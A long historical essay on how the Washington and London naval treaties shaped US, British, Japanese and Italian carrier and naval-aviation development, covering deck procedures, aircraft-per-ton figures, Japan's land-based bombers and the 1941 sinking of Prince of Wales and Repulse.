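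Government research helped all the manufacturers. At NACA's October 1922 meeting, members watched the first run of a wind tunnel filled with compressed air. In an ordinary tunnel, air flows differently around a small model than around a full-size wing, and compressing the air corrects much of the error. In 1928 NACA engineers developed a close-fitting cover for radial engines that sharply reduced their drag. The Navy later had Martin build one extra BM-1 just for NACA's experiments.

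#### The pace of replacement

Between 1922 and 1942 the US Navy introduced six main types of torpedo plane: the DT, the Martin SC, the T3M, the T4M, the TBD and the Grumman TBF. A carrier completed in 1922 could in principle have flown all six by the time it reached the treaty's replacement age.

Four of the six arrived between December 1922 and August 1928, but the fifth did not arrive until October 1937. During that gap the Navy put more of its effort into dive bombers.

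### Dive bombing

The crews who bombed the slow-moving *Iowa* in 1921 mostly missed, partly because they had to judge how far ahead of her to aim. A bomb dropped in level flight from 10,000 feet falls for about 25 seconds. In that time a ship at 30 knots moves about 1,250 feet, and a captain who sees the bomb leave the aircraft has time to turn.

Dive bombing largely removes this problem. The pilot dives steeply, keeps the ship in sight, and releases the bomb at low height. A bomb released at 1,500 feet in a 70-degree dive at 250 mph reaches the sea in less than four seconds, during which the ship moves about 190 feet. The bomb's path differs little from the pilot's line of aim.

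By the same simple physics, a bomb released in a dive would strike at about 480 feet per second, the same speed as one dropped in level flight from 3,600 feet. Dive bombing was therefore a poor way to penetrate a battleship's main armour deck but a very good way to wreck a carrier's flight deck.

American squadrons worked out the tactic with existing fighters. In October 1926 a Navy fighter squadron flying from shore made a mock attack on the fleet's heavy ships as they left San Pedro, California, diving almost vertically from 12,000 feet and taking them completely by surprise. But fighters of that time could carry only small bombs.

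An aeroplane had to be stronger to pull out of a dive with a heavier load. At 250 mph, a pull-out along a curve of 1,500 feet radius loads the wings with almost four times the aircraft's weight. The pilot also had to limit his speed in the dive, or he would run out of height. Designers strengthened the structure and added dive brakes, hinged surfaces that open into the airflow. A bomb released from under the fuselage in a steep dive could hit the propeller, so they also added a frame that swung the bomb clear.

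The Navy ordered the BM in June 1928, and the *Dictionary* describes it as the Navy's first dive bomber able to carry a 1,000-pound bomb. With that load, one small aircraft could seriously damage a carrier or cruiser, and the Navy no longer depended on large, slow torpedo planes for heavy attacks at sea.

### What Reeves changed on the *Langley*

Captain Joseph Reeves took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft squadrons in 1925, after teaching tactics at the Naval War College. That October the retired Admiral William Sims declared that "the fast carrier is the capital ship of the future" (reprinted in MacDonald, 1962, *Carrier Evolution IV*). The American fleet's one carrier was slow and operated about a squadron's worth of aircraft. Reeves gathered his pilots at San Diego and gave them a long list of questions about carrier flying that he admitted he could not answer.

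An aircraft that has landed blocks the deck until the crew moves it clear, while those still in the air burn fuel. The number of aircraft a carrier can use together therefore depends on how quickly it can launch and land them, as well as on how many fit in its hangar.

#### Stopping the aircraft

Carriers needed a way to stop each aeroplane in a short distance. MacDonald describes British gear of the time as relying on air resistance and on cables running the length of the deck. *Langley* added wires across the deck that caught a hook under the aircraft. Her lengthwise wires, about ten inches above the deck, kept a landing aircraft from swerving, but pilots disliked them. The Navy still fitted a modified version in *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and used it until 1929, then relied on crosswise wires alone.

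A faster ship made aircraft easier to stop. The energy that the arresting gear must absorb rises with the square of the aircraft's speed relative to the deck, and a ship steaming into the wind reduces that speed. An aeroplane that lands at 60 mph in still air would meet the deck of *Langley* at about 43 mph if the ship were making 15 knots. On *Lexington*, at 30 knots, it would meet the deck at about 25 mph, and the gear would have to absorb only about a third as much energy. *Yorktown*, completed in 1937, had gear that could stop a 16,000-pound aircraft moving at 85 mph relative to her deck, which was ample for any American carrier aircraft of 1941.

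#### Barrier and deck park

Without some protection for parked aircraft, a crew has to send each aeroplane below before the next one lands. *Lexington*'s designers expected each of her lifts to make a round trip in four minutes. At that rate, a ship with one lift would have needed 72 minutes to land and stow a squadron of 18.

Reeves's crews put up a crash barrier instead, a fence of wires across the middle of the deck. If a landing aeroplane missed the arresting wires, the barrier stopped it before it reached the aircraft parked ahead. After a safe landing, the crew lowered the barrier, pushed the aeroplane forward and raised the barrier again.

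If this took 90 seconds an aircraft, the same squadron could land in 27 minutes. The last pilot would wait 45 minutes less, saving enough fuel to fly 60 miles at 80 mph, so he could attack a target 30 miles farther away. The change in deck procedure could thus extend the DT's radius of about 135 miles by over a fifth, with no change to the aircraft.

The faster cycle depended on specialised crews. Naval Gazing (2025) credits Reeves and *Langley*'s second-in-command, John Towers, with dividing the work into single jobs and giving each group its own shirt colour. Men in green freed each aircraft from the wires, men in blue pushed it forward, and others refuelled and checked it. American carriers still use a version of the system.

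Once aircraft could stay on deck safely, the hangar no longer limited how many a ship could carry. *Lexington*'s hangar floor measured about 33,500 square feet. An SBD, whose wings did not fold, took up a rectangle of about 1,370 square feet, so 24 of them would have filled the hangar unless the crew overlapped their wings. The flight deck was more than twice as large. American crews kept most of the air group there and used the hangar mainly for repairs.

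By the usual account, *Langley* went from operating about 14 aircraft to 42 by 1928. The Navy had not enlarged the ship or her deck. Some histories give only a rough figure, that Reeves more than doubled the number of aircraft she carried, and the size of the increase depends on the early figure used. According to a U.S. Navy history, he pushed his crews to their limit in the fleet's annual exercise of 1926 because senior officers had been using the ship mostly for defence.

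The method had drawbacks. Aircraft parked forward after landing had to be moved back to the stern before they could take off again. *Saratoga*'s captain reported during her first year that this needed "a great deal of re-spotting", and he asked for an extra lift near the stern of the next carrier. Salt water and weather also damaged aircraft left on deck. Even so, *Saratoga* launched about 70 aircraft in a mock raid on the Panama Canal in January 1929, roughly the whole ready force that Perham's office had hoped to fit into her.

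### Aircraft per thousand tons

The table compares five carriers by the size of their normal air group, excluding spare aircraft. *Akagi* appears twice because Japan rebuilt her in the 1930s. Navies counted aircraft in different ways, so small differences between the ships mean little.

| Carrier | Year | Standard displacement (tons) | Aircraft | Aircraft per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* (US) | 1927 | 33,000 | 78 | 2.4 |
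| *Akagi* (Japan), as first converted | 1927 | 26,900 | 60 | 2.2 |
| *Ranger* (US) | 1934 | 14,500 | 75 | 5.2 |
| *Yorktown* (US) | 1937 | 19,800 | 78 | 3.9 |
| *Akagi*, after rebuilding | 1938 | 36,500 | 66 | 1.8 |
| *Ark Royal* (Britain) | 1938 | 22,000 | 60 | 2.7 |

The displacements for *Lexington* and the first *Akagi* are the declared ones. *Lexington* actually displaced about 36,000 tons, because the US Navy claimed the treaty's 3,000-ton allowance for added protection while still building her. Her true figure is therefore 2.2.

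Aircraft took up very little of a carrier's tonnage. Seventy-eight aircraft as heavy as an empty SBD-5 would weigh about 230 tons, roughly 1 per cent of *Yorktown*'s standard displacement. A carrier needs tonnage for its flight deck, for the speed to create wind over it, and for protection.

Scaling a ship down reduces her weight with the cube of her length but her deck area only with the square, so a smaller ship has more deck per ton. This accounts for an advantage of about 30 per cent for *Ranger* over *Lexington*, but *Ranger* held more than twice as many aircraft per ton.

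Most of the remaining gap came from what the bigger ship carried besides aircraft. *Lexington* had the hull and engines of a battlecruiser, a belt of side armour, and eight 8-inch guns. In January 1922 the Bureau of Aeronautics, the Navy's aviation office, had argued for 6-inch guns and no anti-aircraft guns, saying that a carrier's own aircraft should defend her. The General Board overruled it. *Yorktown*, which the Navy designed as a carrier from the start, had a slightly larger hangar floor than *Lexington* on 55 per cent of the tonnage.

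Rear Admiral William Moffett, head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, was right when he argued in the late 1920s that small carriers could operate more aircraft for the same tonnage. After *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the United States had 69,000 tons left under its cap. That tonnage would have held about 357 aircraft at *Ranger*'s number of aircraft per ton, and about 272 at *Yorktown*'s. In 1927 the General Board recommended five ships of 13,800 tons each, which would have used all the remaining tonnage.

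The board changed its mind before *Ranger* was launched. MacDonald recounts that the lowest bid exceeded the budget by more than $2 million, and that the Navy cut her catapults, some of her arresting gear and her torpedo planes. She was also slow for a carrier, at about 29 knots, and had little protection against torpedoes. The board decided that a useful carrier needed at least 20,000 tons, and *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* followed. The Navy gave up room for some 85 aircraft under the tonnage cap in exchange for speed and a better chance of surviving a hit. Aircraft per ton measures how much striking power a ship could carry, but it doesn't account for either advantage.

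#### Why British carriers held fewer

*Ark Royal* was larger than *Yorktown* but usually operated fewer aircraft. Her designers had planned for 72, which would have given her 3.3 per thousand tons, so part of the shortfall came from a lack of aircraft and crews rather than a lack of space.

The Royal Air Force controlled British naval flying from 1918. Its branch for ships' aircraft, the Fleet Air Arm, was formed in 1924 and passed to the Royal Navy only in 1937, as Naval History and Heritage Command notes. For most of the period, then, the officers who designed carriers did not control the supply of aircraft for them. The Navy also had no equivalent of Moffett, who had his own bureau, to press for more aircraft.

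British practice also held aircraft numbers down. Crews normally stowed every aircraft in the hangar, so hangar space limited how many a ship carried. The Royal Navy had no arresting wires for several years after it gave up lengthwise wires, and it adopted the crash barrier only in the late 1930s, about a decade after the Americans. Until then, its crews generally cleared each aircraft off the deck before the next one landed.

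The British had sensible reasons for keeping aircraft below deck. They expected their carriers to work in the North Atlantic, where a gale could badly damage an aeroplane on deck, and in narrow seas within reach of enemy airfields. The next class, beginning with *Illustrious* in 1940, had an armoured hangar. *Illustrious* displaced about 23,000 tons and had room for 36 aircraft, or 1.6 per thousand tons. In the Pacific, where the threat from shore was less constant, the Americans preferred to carry more fighters and bombers.

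### A worked example

For the American cap, a simple measure of striking power is:

S = N × L × R

Here N is the number of aircraft that 135,000 tons of carriers could operate, L is the weapon load of one aircraft in pounds, and R is its radius in miles, or half its range. Their product, S, is in pound-miles. A force that can take one ton of bombs 200 miles has the same S as one that can take two tons 100 miles.

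Each date needs a representative ship and aircraft:

- 1922: the density of *Hōshō* and of the early *Lexington* plans, with the DT-2;
- 1930: *Lexington* with the T4M-1, assuming a torpedo of the same weight as the DT's;
- 1941: *Yorktown*, first with the TBD-1 and then with the SBD-1.

| | 1922 | 1930 | 1941, torpedo planes | 1941, dive bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft per 1,000 tons | 2.0 | 2.36 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
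| Aircraft in 135,000 tons | 270 | 319 | 532 | 532 |
| Load (lb) | 1,835 | 1,835 | 1,850 | 1,000 |
| Radius (miles) | 135 | 182 | 218 | 430 |
| Striking power (million pound-miles) | 67 | 107 | 215 | 229 |
| Factor over 1922 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The cap had expired by 1941, so the last two columns use it only for comparison. The comparison is still realistic because the six carriers the Navy had counted against the cap and still had in service that year totaled about 134,800 tons.

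The number of torpedo planes roughly doubled, their range rose by about 60 per cent, and their load stayed the same. Dive bombers reached almost the same total with little more than half the load but over three times the range.

The factor depends more on the starting point than on the choice of aircraft. At the density *Langley* achieved in 1925, the tonnage cap would have allowed about 160 aircraft, and the factor for 1941 becomes 5.4 with torpedo planes or 5.7 with dive bombers. Even this overstates what carriers could do in the early 1920s, since it assumes that a whole air group of DTs could have operated from a deck. At the later end of the comparison, *Yorktown*'s sister ship *Hornet* had only 64 aircraft in her first operational group in early 1942, and using that number lowers the torpedo-plane factor to 2.6.

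The calculation also assumes that every aircraft carried a torpedo or a bomb. Carriers always kept some fighters, so all the totals are too high. The factors would still hold if the share of attack aircraft had stayed constant, but it rose. In 1936 *Lexington* had 38 bombers among 79 aircraft. In December 1941 her sister *Saratoga* had 53 among 66, because squadrons that had once only scouted now flew the SBD, which could both scout and bomb. Counting only attack aircraft would therefore raise the 1941 factor.

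### What the measure leaves out

An aircraft's attack radius was much shorter than half its range, because it also needed fuel to wait for the others to take off, search for a moving target, fight, and find its own ship, which had moved. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American dive bombers attacked from no more than about half the 430 miles in the table, and several still ran out of petrol on the way home. Aircraft needed the same allowances in 1922, so the error in the factors is smaller than the error in the radius.

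The measure also leaves out speed, which doubled. A faster attacker gives the defenders less warning and spends less time under fire. Multiplying the result by the increase in speed would give a factor between 6 and 9 for 1941, but the defenders' fighters became faster too.

The formula's most serious omissions are accuracy and the chance of survival. Based on pounds and miles, it rates the TBD and the SBD almost equally. At Midway, *Hornet*'s torpedo squadron lost all 15 of its TBDs, and only one crewman survived. The torpedo squadrons from the other two American carriers also lost heavily, and none of their torpedoes did any damage. SBD dive bombers from *Enterprise* and *Yorktown* sank all four Japanese carriers. The torpedo planes were vulnerable because they had to fly low, straight and slow to drop their weapons.

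Aircraft also outgrew the ships. A loaded DT-2 weighed 7,291 pounds and a loaded TBD 10,261. As built, one of *Lexington*'s two lifts could raise only 6,000 pounds, less than the weight of an empty SBD-5. *Lexington*'s air group had 79 aircraft in 1936, while *Saratoga*'s had 66 five years later, although *Saratoga* had less space than usual because she was also delivering 14 Marine fighters to Wake Island.

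Folding wings recovered much of the lost space. They cut the TBD's span from 50 feet to under 26. The larger TBF, which replaced it in 1942, folded from 54 feet to 19. The Navy's standard fighter also received folding wings that year, and by August *Saratoga* was operating 90 aircraft, up from 66 the previous December.

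## Did navies get around the carrier cap with land-based aircraft?

Japan partly got around the cap by building up a force of long-range torpedo bombers during the 1930s, which flew from airfields and so counted towards no treaty limit. On 10 December 1941 those bombers sank two British capital ships in about two hours. The treaties gave the Japanese navy a reason to spend more on aircraft and help to explain why the spending rose when it did. But Japan also held islands across the route an American fleet would have to take, and it would probably have wanted bombers there even without a cap on carriers. The United States, Britain and Italy had carrier caps too, and none of them built a comparable force.

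### A plan for the weaker fleet

Japanese planners expected to fight the US Navy with fewer battleships, so they hoped to sink enough American ships during the Pacific crossing to make the main battle even. Cho (2017) describes the plan in *International Relations, New Technology, and Adaptation of the Military Innovation*, drawing on the standard English-language histories, Evans and Peattie's *Kaigun* and Peattie's *Sunburst*. Submarines would wait off Hawaii and attack the American fleet as it came out. Large cruisers would then attack it at night with torpedoes, and the Japanese battleships would fight the remaining ships west of the Mariana Islands.

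The London treaty of 1930 damaged this plan because it limited the total tonnage of cruisers and submarines, which the Washington Treaty had not done. Japan had asked for 78,000 tons of submarines and got 52,700. It had also asked for heavy cruiser tonnage equal to 70 per cent of America's and had to accept 60, although the Americans promised to finish three of their ships late. The chief of the naval staff, Kato Hiroharu, tried to persuade the Emperor to block the treaty, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

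After losing that argument, the naval staff looked for another way to wear down an approaching fleet, and no treaty limited aircraft. In October 1930, less than six months after the signing, the New Zealand Herald's *Japanese Budget* (1930) reported that the navy had raised its request to £60 million to pay for a great expansion of its air force, while the Finance Ministry was trying to cut spending. The navy's total budget fell by 23.8 per cent in 1931, but Cho states that aviation spending rose by 9.1 per cent, to 17.9 per cent of the total. Those figures cannot all be right, because aviation's share in 1930 was 14.3 per cent, and such a rise in spending would have brought it to about 20 per cent. Either way, aviation's share grew.

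The Japanese navy planned its expansion in a series of "Circle" programmes, starting in 1931. According to the encyclopedia article *Imperial Japanese Navy Air Service*, the programmes provided for 12 more air groups, and Circle One concentrated on new types, including large flying boats and land-based attack aircraft. Circle Two, in 1934, added more aircraft and two carriers.

### The G3M and the G4M

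Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, took charge of the technical side of the Japanese navy's aviation department at the end of 1930, just after serving as a naval adviser at the London conference. He wanted Japanese firms to design their own aircraft, and from 1932 the navy made them compete for each new type. A losing firm might then have to build the winner's design or supply engines for it, so several factories could work on the best aircraft. Cho notes that range topped the navy's performance requirements from 1930.

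The navy's arsenal at Hiro built the first large land-based attack aircraft, the G2H, which flew in 1933. It was underpowered, and production stopped at eight. At Mitsubishi, Honjō Kirō designed a smaller long-range reconnaissance prototype, which flew in 1934, and then a bomber based on it, which flew in July 1935. The navy adopted the bomber in 1936 as the Type 96 land-based attack aircraft, or G3M.

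In August 1937, G3Ms from Formosa (now Taiwan) and Kyushu crossed the East China Sea to bomb Chinese cities, and Chinese fighters shot down many of them. That autumn the navy asked Mitsubishi for a faster successor with even more range, still on two engines. Honjō met the requirement by filling the wings with fuel tanks that had no protective lining. Plane Encyclopedia's *Mitsubishi G4M1 Model 11 "Betty"* also attributes the G4M's range and speed to the lack of protection for crew and fuel. The G4M first flew in October 1939 and reached the squadrons in 1941 as the Type 1.

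The figures below come from the Admiralty's *Loss of H.M. Ships Prince of Wales and Repulse* (1955), a staff history that used Japanese records and statements by Japanese officers.

| | G3M (Type 96) | G4M (Type 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Entered service | 1936 | 1941 |
| Crew | 7 | 7 |
| Range (miles) | 2,125 | 3,075 |
| Bomb load (lb) | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| Cruising speed (mph) | 157 | 145 |

Both types could instead carry an 800-kilogram (1,760-pound) torpedo, close to the load of an American carrier torpedo plane of the time, but they could fly farther. Tsukamoto, in *Naval Air Operation*, puts the combat radius of the land-based bomber at 650 miles, about three times that of a Douglas TBD if the TBD's radius is taken as half its range, or 218 miles.

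That radius suited the islands that the League of Nations had given Japan to govern after the First World War. Saipan in the Marianas is about 680 miles from Truk in the Carolines, and Truk is about 1,090 miles from Kwajalein in the Marshalls. Bombers on those three islands could cover a continuous belt of ocean more than 2,800 miles long, across the route from Hawaii to the Philippines. The League's terms forbade military bases there, but bombers with that range could stay in Japan during peacetime and fly out in stages when war came.

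The measure of striking power used earlier for carriers (aircraft multiplied by load and radius) gives an idea of what the treaties left uncounted. The naval air flotilla near Saigon in December 1941 had 98 of these bombers. With a torpedo each and a radius of 650 miles, they had a striking power of about 112 million pound-miles. Japan's treaty allowance of 81,000 tons, filled with American carriers and TBDs of 1941, would have provided about 129 million. So one flotilla, which used no treaty tonnage, had almost nine-tenths of the striking power of the whole allowance. The comparison favors the bombers in one respect, because it leaves out a carrier's ability to steam nearly 700 miles in a day.

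### The attack of 10 December 1941

Britain sent the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* to Singapore in late 1941, hoping to deter Japan from war. *Prince of Wales* was new and designed to the treaty maximum of 35,000 tons, while *Repulse* dated from the First World War. The Admiralty had meant to send the carrier *Indomitable* too, but it had run aground.

Japanese troops landed in Malaya and Siam on 8 December. That evening Admiral Sir Tom Phillips took the two ships and four destroyers north to attack the transports. He had asked for fighters over the landing area on the 10th. Nearly eight hours after sailing, he learned from Singapore that he would not get them, because the Japanese were taking the airfield at Kota Bharu, on the north-east coast. London had approved four squadrons of long-range fighters to protect the fleet but had not sent them, and the short-range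 fighters at Singapore could not fly that far.

Phillips continued, relying on surprise. According to the Admiralty history, he underestimated the risk because in two years of war torpedo aircraft had never attacked at long range, and dive bombers had kept within 200 miles of their airfields. Reports on Japanese airmen had also been unfavourable for years. Pyke (2017) found the same attitude in the aircraft industry, where a man from the Bristol company called the Japanese "notorious copyists", although by then they were designing capable aircraft such as the G3M.

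A Japanese submarine sighted the ships on the afternoon of the 9th, and seaplanes from Japanese cruisers found them a few hours later. With surprise gone, Phillips turned back. Around midnight he received a false report of a landing at Kuantan, near his route home and 400 miles from the Japanese airfields, and he went to investigate.

The Japanese had trouble finding the ships. Their bombers searched on the night of the 9th and saw nothing in the bad weather. Another submarine sighted the ships at 2:21 the next morning, and at about 7 o'clock the flotilla sent out 84 aircraft, 34 with bombs and 50 with torpedoes. They flew south until they could see Singapore and found the ships only on the way back. By then, one flight of bombers had attacked a destroyer far to the south-east. In the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's interrogation *Operations of 22nd Air Flotilla in Malaya* (1945),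 Captain Sonokawa Kameo, who had commanded one of the three air groups but had not flown that day, recalled that the leader of another formation released his bombs too early by mistake and the rest did the same.

The ships opened fire at 11:13. Bombers at about 10,000 feet hit *Repulse* once, and the bomb burst on her armour without harming her engines. Torpedo planes then attacked *Prince of Wales* from the side and hit her near the stern at 11:44. Water flooded one engine room and several other compartments, and both port propellers stopped. The loss of power and a 13-degree lean to port put nearly all her 5.25-inch guns, her main defence against aircraft, out of action. *Repulse* avoided many torpedoes by turning parallel to them, until aircraft attacked her from several directions at once. She sank at 12:33, and *Prince of Wales* sank at 1:20.

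| | Admiralty | USSBS (Sonokawa) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sent | 84 | 88 |
| Hits on *Repulse* | 1 bomb, 5 torpedoes | 1 or 2 bombs, about 12 torpedoes |
| Hits on *Prince of Wales* | 1 bomb, about 6 torpedoes | 1 bomb, 10 torpedoes |
| Aircraft lost | 4 | 4 |

The Admiralty's hit counts are more reliable because they come from survivors of the ships, whereas airmen in a fast attack tend to count the same hit twice. The Admiralty's count may still be too high for *Prince of Wales*, because divers who later surveyed the wreck found signs of only four torpedo hits. By the Admiralty's count, about 11 of 50 torpedo planes scored hits, or 22 per cent. The British lost 840 men, 513 of them from *Repulse*. If the Japanese lost four aircraft with crews of seven, 28 of their airmen would have died.

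Phillips might still have had fighter cover if he had called for it earlier. He had kept radio silence, and nobody at Singapore knew he was off Kuantan until about 11:30, when a reconnaissance plane he had sent ashore brought the news. At 11:58 the captain of *Repulse* signalled that aircraft were bombing her. The message took 21 minutes to reach air headquarters, a small force of fighters left 7 minutes later, and they arrived 49 minutes after that, as *Prince of Wales* was sinking. If Phillips had sent the same message at 10:20, when his lookouts saw a shadowing aircraft, the fighters could have arrived at about 11:37, just before the first torpedo hit. The Japanese bombers had no escort, so even a few short-range fighters would probably have made some of them miss or turn back, though they would not have stopped 50 torpedo planes.

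### How far the attack confirmed the fears of 1922

Salmond had warned in 1922 that the treaty limited the battleship but left aircraft, its most formidable enemy, free to develop. The attack supported his warning more strongly than the 1921 tests could have, because the ships were moving, crewed and firing back, and one of them was among the newest battleships afloat. In 1921 Johnson had expected shore-based aircraft to sink ships 100 to 200 miles out, and twenty years later they sank these ships at 400 miles.

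It also supported some of the doubts of 1921. One high-level bomb hit each ship, and neither went through the main armoured deck, just as no bomb had gone through the *Ostfriesland*'s. Torpedoes, which Mitchell had not been allowed to use, did the damage. The American Joint Board had worried that aircraft would struggle to find a fleet in bad weather, and on the night of 9 December the bombers did struggle. They had been sent out in response to sightings by submarines.

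Johnson had also argued that fighters could protect a fleet from heavy bombers, but Phillips had no fighters to test this. The test came ten weeks later, on 20 February 1942, when seventeen unescorted G4Ms attacked the American carrier *Lexington* near Rabaul, in the south-west Pacific. Her fighters and guns shot down or fatally damaged fifteen of them, and no bomb hit her. The G4M caught fire very easily because its fuel tanks were unprotected.

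The G3M used in the attack was a purpose-built warplane, not the converted airliner the Washington experts had feared, and its crews had trained with live torpedoes and at night. In this case, conversion was mostly from military to civilian use. In 1939 a Japanese newspaper sent a G3M with its military equipment removed on a publicity flight around the world, and Japanese airlines flew others as transports.

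### Did the treaties drive Japan ashore?

The case that the Japanese navy used land-based aircraft to get around treaty limits rests on timing and on its need to make up for the ships it could not build. Citing Evans and Peattie, Cho argues that aircraft and carriers became critical to the navy's plan against the American fleet once the London treaty had limited cruisers and submarines. He also cites the Japanese historian Yamada, who holds that the navy expanded its air arm because the treaties did not restrict aircraft. The October 1930 funding request and the land-based aircraft in the 1931 programme fit this view well.

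But in this account, the limits on cruisers and submarines mattered more. Japan's carrier cap had been 81,000 tons since 1922, and its navy was still below that limit when it began work on the G3M. The declared tonnage of carriers in service in 1935 was roughly as follows:

| Navy | Carrier cap (tons) | In service, 1935 | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | 92,000 | 68% |
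| British Empire | 135,000 | 115,000 | 85% |
| Japan | 81,000 | 68,000 | 84% |
| Italy | 60,000 | 0 | 0% |

Japan had plans for its remaining carrier tonnage, and its designers certainly had the cap in mind. They kept the small carrier *Ryūjō* under 10,000 tons so that she would not count toward it, but she counted under the London treaty anyway. They also designed some auxiliary ships for quick conversion into carriers. Still, a navy that wanted bombers at sea in 1932 could have laid down another small carrier before turning to land-based aircraft.

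Three other facts weaken the claim. Aviation's share of the navy's budget was growing long before 1930, from 0.4 per cent in 1916 to 8.7 per cent in 1923. The idea of wearing down the American fleet first appeared in Japanese policy in 1918, before any treaty. And the navy ordered the G4M in 1937, when the Washington and London limits had lapsed and it was free to build as many carriers as it could afford. It launched or completed six carriers between 1937 and 1941 and went on buying land-based bombers.

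Tsukamoto attributes the bombers mainly to geography. Japan expected to fight near islands it already held, so it could use airfields there, and he thinks this is also why its navy could accept carriers with fewer aircraft than American ones. The United States would have to cross the Pacific, and because the Washington Treaty barred it from strengthening Guam, it had no base closer than Hawaii that it could properly defend. It therefore needed carriers to bring its aircraft within range.

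One could still argue that the plan itself followed from the 10:6 ratio, which left Japan needing some way to make up the difference. That depends on what Japan would have had without a treaty. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, doubts that Congress would have paid for the American battleship programme of 1916, and thinks that even if it had, Japan would probably have ended up well above three-fifths of American strength. But by Cho's figures, the American economy in 1921 was 9.7 times the size of Japan's, and Japan was already spending more than 35 per cent of its national budget on warships, which it could not have kept up for long. A Congress alarmed by a growing Japanese fleet might also have been more generous than Andrade expects. On balance, Japan would probably have been the weaker side even without a treaty and would have wanted a cheap way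 to wear down the American fleet. The London treaty then made aircraft more urgent and helped the Japanese navy get money for them.

Whatever the cause, land-based bombers did substitute for carriers, letting Japan fight two large naval campaigns at once with only enough carriers for one. According to a Japanese account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, most of the carriers went to Pearl Harbor, so the invasions of Malaya and the Philippines had to rely mainly on shore-based aircraft. Each advance aimed to capture airfields for the next.

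Land-based aircraft were a much poorer substitute once the other side had many carriers. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, on how the war changed ideas of sea power, fleets in the later campaigns could attack shore-based aircraft on their own airfields before an invasion. Carriers can gather against one island at a time, while the defender has to spread its aircraft over many.

### Why the other navies did not follow

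The United States had the least reason to evade its cap, because Congress would not pay for enough carriers to reach it. In May 1930 a bill to bring the Navy up to treaty strength included 69,000 tons of carriers, but Andrade records that Congress took no action on the bill. President Hoover also opposed building up to the treaty limits. The Navy spent the early 1930s asking for carriers that the treaties already allowed.

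The U.S. Navy also competed with the Army for control of land-based aircraft. A 1920 law had given the Army control of air operations from land bases, with vague exceptions for naval stations, and the two services argued for years over who should defend the coast. In December 1925, after hearing more than 150 witnesses, a House committee under Florian Lampert concluded that the services had "never agreed on a definite air policy". The committee asked Congress to define each service's field by law, in recommendations reprinted by the U.S. Naval Institute. In 1931 the Army's chief of staff, Douglas MacArthur, and the Navy's chief, William Pratt, agreed that the Army's aircraft would defend the coast and the Navy's would stay with the fleet. The Navy dropped the agreement after Pratt retired in 1933.

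Army airmen used coast defence to persuade Congress to buy heavy bombers, though they were more interested in bombing factories. At Midway in 1942, Army B-17s from the island bombed the Japanese fleet from high altitude and hit nothing. By then the Navy was about to get its own long-range land bombers. Other Army crews later did far better at low level. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sinking Ships* describes the heavy losses that land-based bombers inflicted on shipping from the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March 1943 onwards. General George Kenney, who commanded them, preferred them to carrier aircraft, which carried less fuel and smaller loads.

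In the meantime the Navy had flying boats, which were plainly naval and needed only sheltered water and a supply ship. This made them useful in the Pacific, where the Washington Treaty restricted new bases. The Consolidated PBY Catalina entered service in 1936 and could fly more than 2,000 miles. The Navy classed it as a patrol bomber, and it could carry bombs or torpedoes. In the fleet exercises of the late 1930s its crews practised daylight bombing attacks on carriers and other warships. It came closer than any other American aircraft to doing the G3M's job, but its top speed was under 200 mph and it served mainly as a scout.

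In Britain the Royal Air Force kept the shore-based aircraft even after the Royal Navy regained control of carrier flying in 1937. Tsukamoto points out that Britain also faced the threat of bombing from the continent and could not put its money into naval aircraft alone. In the 1920s the RAF offered to defend Singapore with torpedo bombers in place of some of the heavy coastal guns, but the Army and the Admiralty preferred guns. In December 1941 the RAF's two torpedo squadrons at Singapore still flew the Vickers Vildebeest, a biplane from the early 1930s that could barely exceed 150 mph.

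Italy depended on shore bases more than any other naval power, but not because of the cap. Admiral Acton had argued in Washington for enough tonnage to build two carriers, but Italy then built none. Its air force became independent in 1923 and took charge of almost all military flying, and many Italian leaders believed that having a long peninsula in the middle of the Mediterranean made carriers unnecessary. The airfields were well placed, but the air force had trained mainly for high-level bombing and entered the war in June 1940 without an operational torpedo squadron. In the fighting off Calabria that July, its bombers attacked the British fleet repeatedly, hit one cruiser, and bombed some Italian ships by mistake. After losing three heavy cruisers off Cape Matapan in March 1941, one of them crippled by British carrier aircraft, Italy began converting the liner *Roma* into a carrier, which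 never entered service.

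## Did the treaties slow naval aviation or speed it up?

The Washington Treaty probably brought forward the first large, fast carriers by several years, because it stopped navies from completing battlecruisers but let them finish some of the hulls as carriers. Its tonnage cap distorted the designs of some later ships but did little to restrict the number of carriers until the mid-1930s. In the United States, France and Italy, the main limit was what governments would pay for.

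### Carriers from condemned hulls

American naval officers wanted carriers before the conference. In the summer of 1919 the General Board called aircraft "an essential arm of the fleet", as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* records. Every building programme the board sent to Congress from 1918 until the treaty included at least one carrier, but Congress authorised none, according to the political scientist Emily Goldman, whom Tangredi (2021) cites in *Sizing the Carriers*. Congress paid only to convert the *Langley* from a coal ship.

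The treaty gave Congress a cheaper way to buy carriers. The Navy had six *Lexington*-class battlecruisers under construction, all of which it would now have to scrap or convert. It estimated that a new carrier would cost $27.1 million, while finishing one of the two most advanced hulls as a carrier would cost $22.4 million on top of the $6.7 million already spent on it. Conversion therefore looked about 17 per cent cheaper, but the estimates were far too low. *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact?* (Alvey, 2023) puts the final cost at over $40 million a ship, more than twice the limit Congress first set.

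A converted battlecruiser had 16 per cent less hangar space than the Navy's design for a new carrier and was half a knot slower, but it had better protection against torpedoes and more room for bombs.

Without the treaties, the U.S. Navy would probably not have ordered carriers as large as *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Tangredi points out that in the 1920s even the Navy's strongest supporters of aviation, including Moffett, thought many small carriers would be more useful than a few large ones. Fleet exercises with the two ships changed their minds, and in 1932 the ships carried out a mock surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Their long decks could also take the heavier aircraft of the 1930s without constant alteration.

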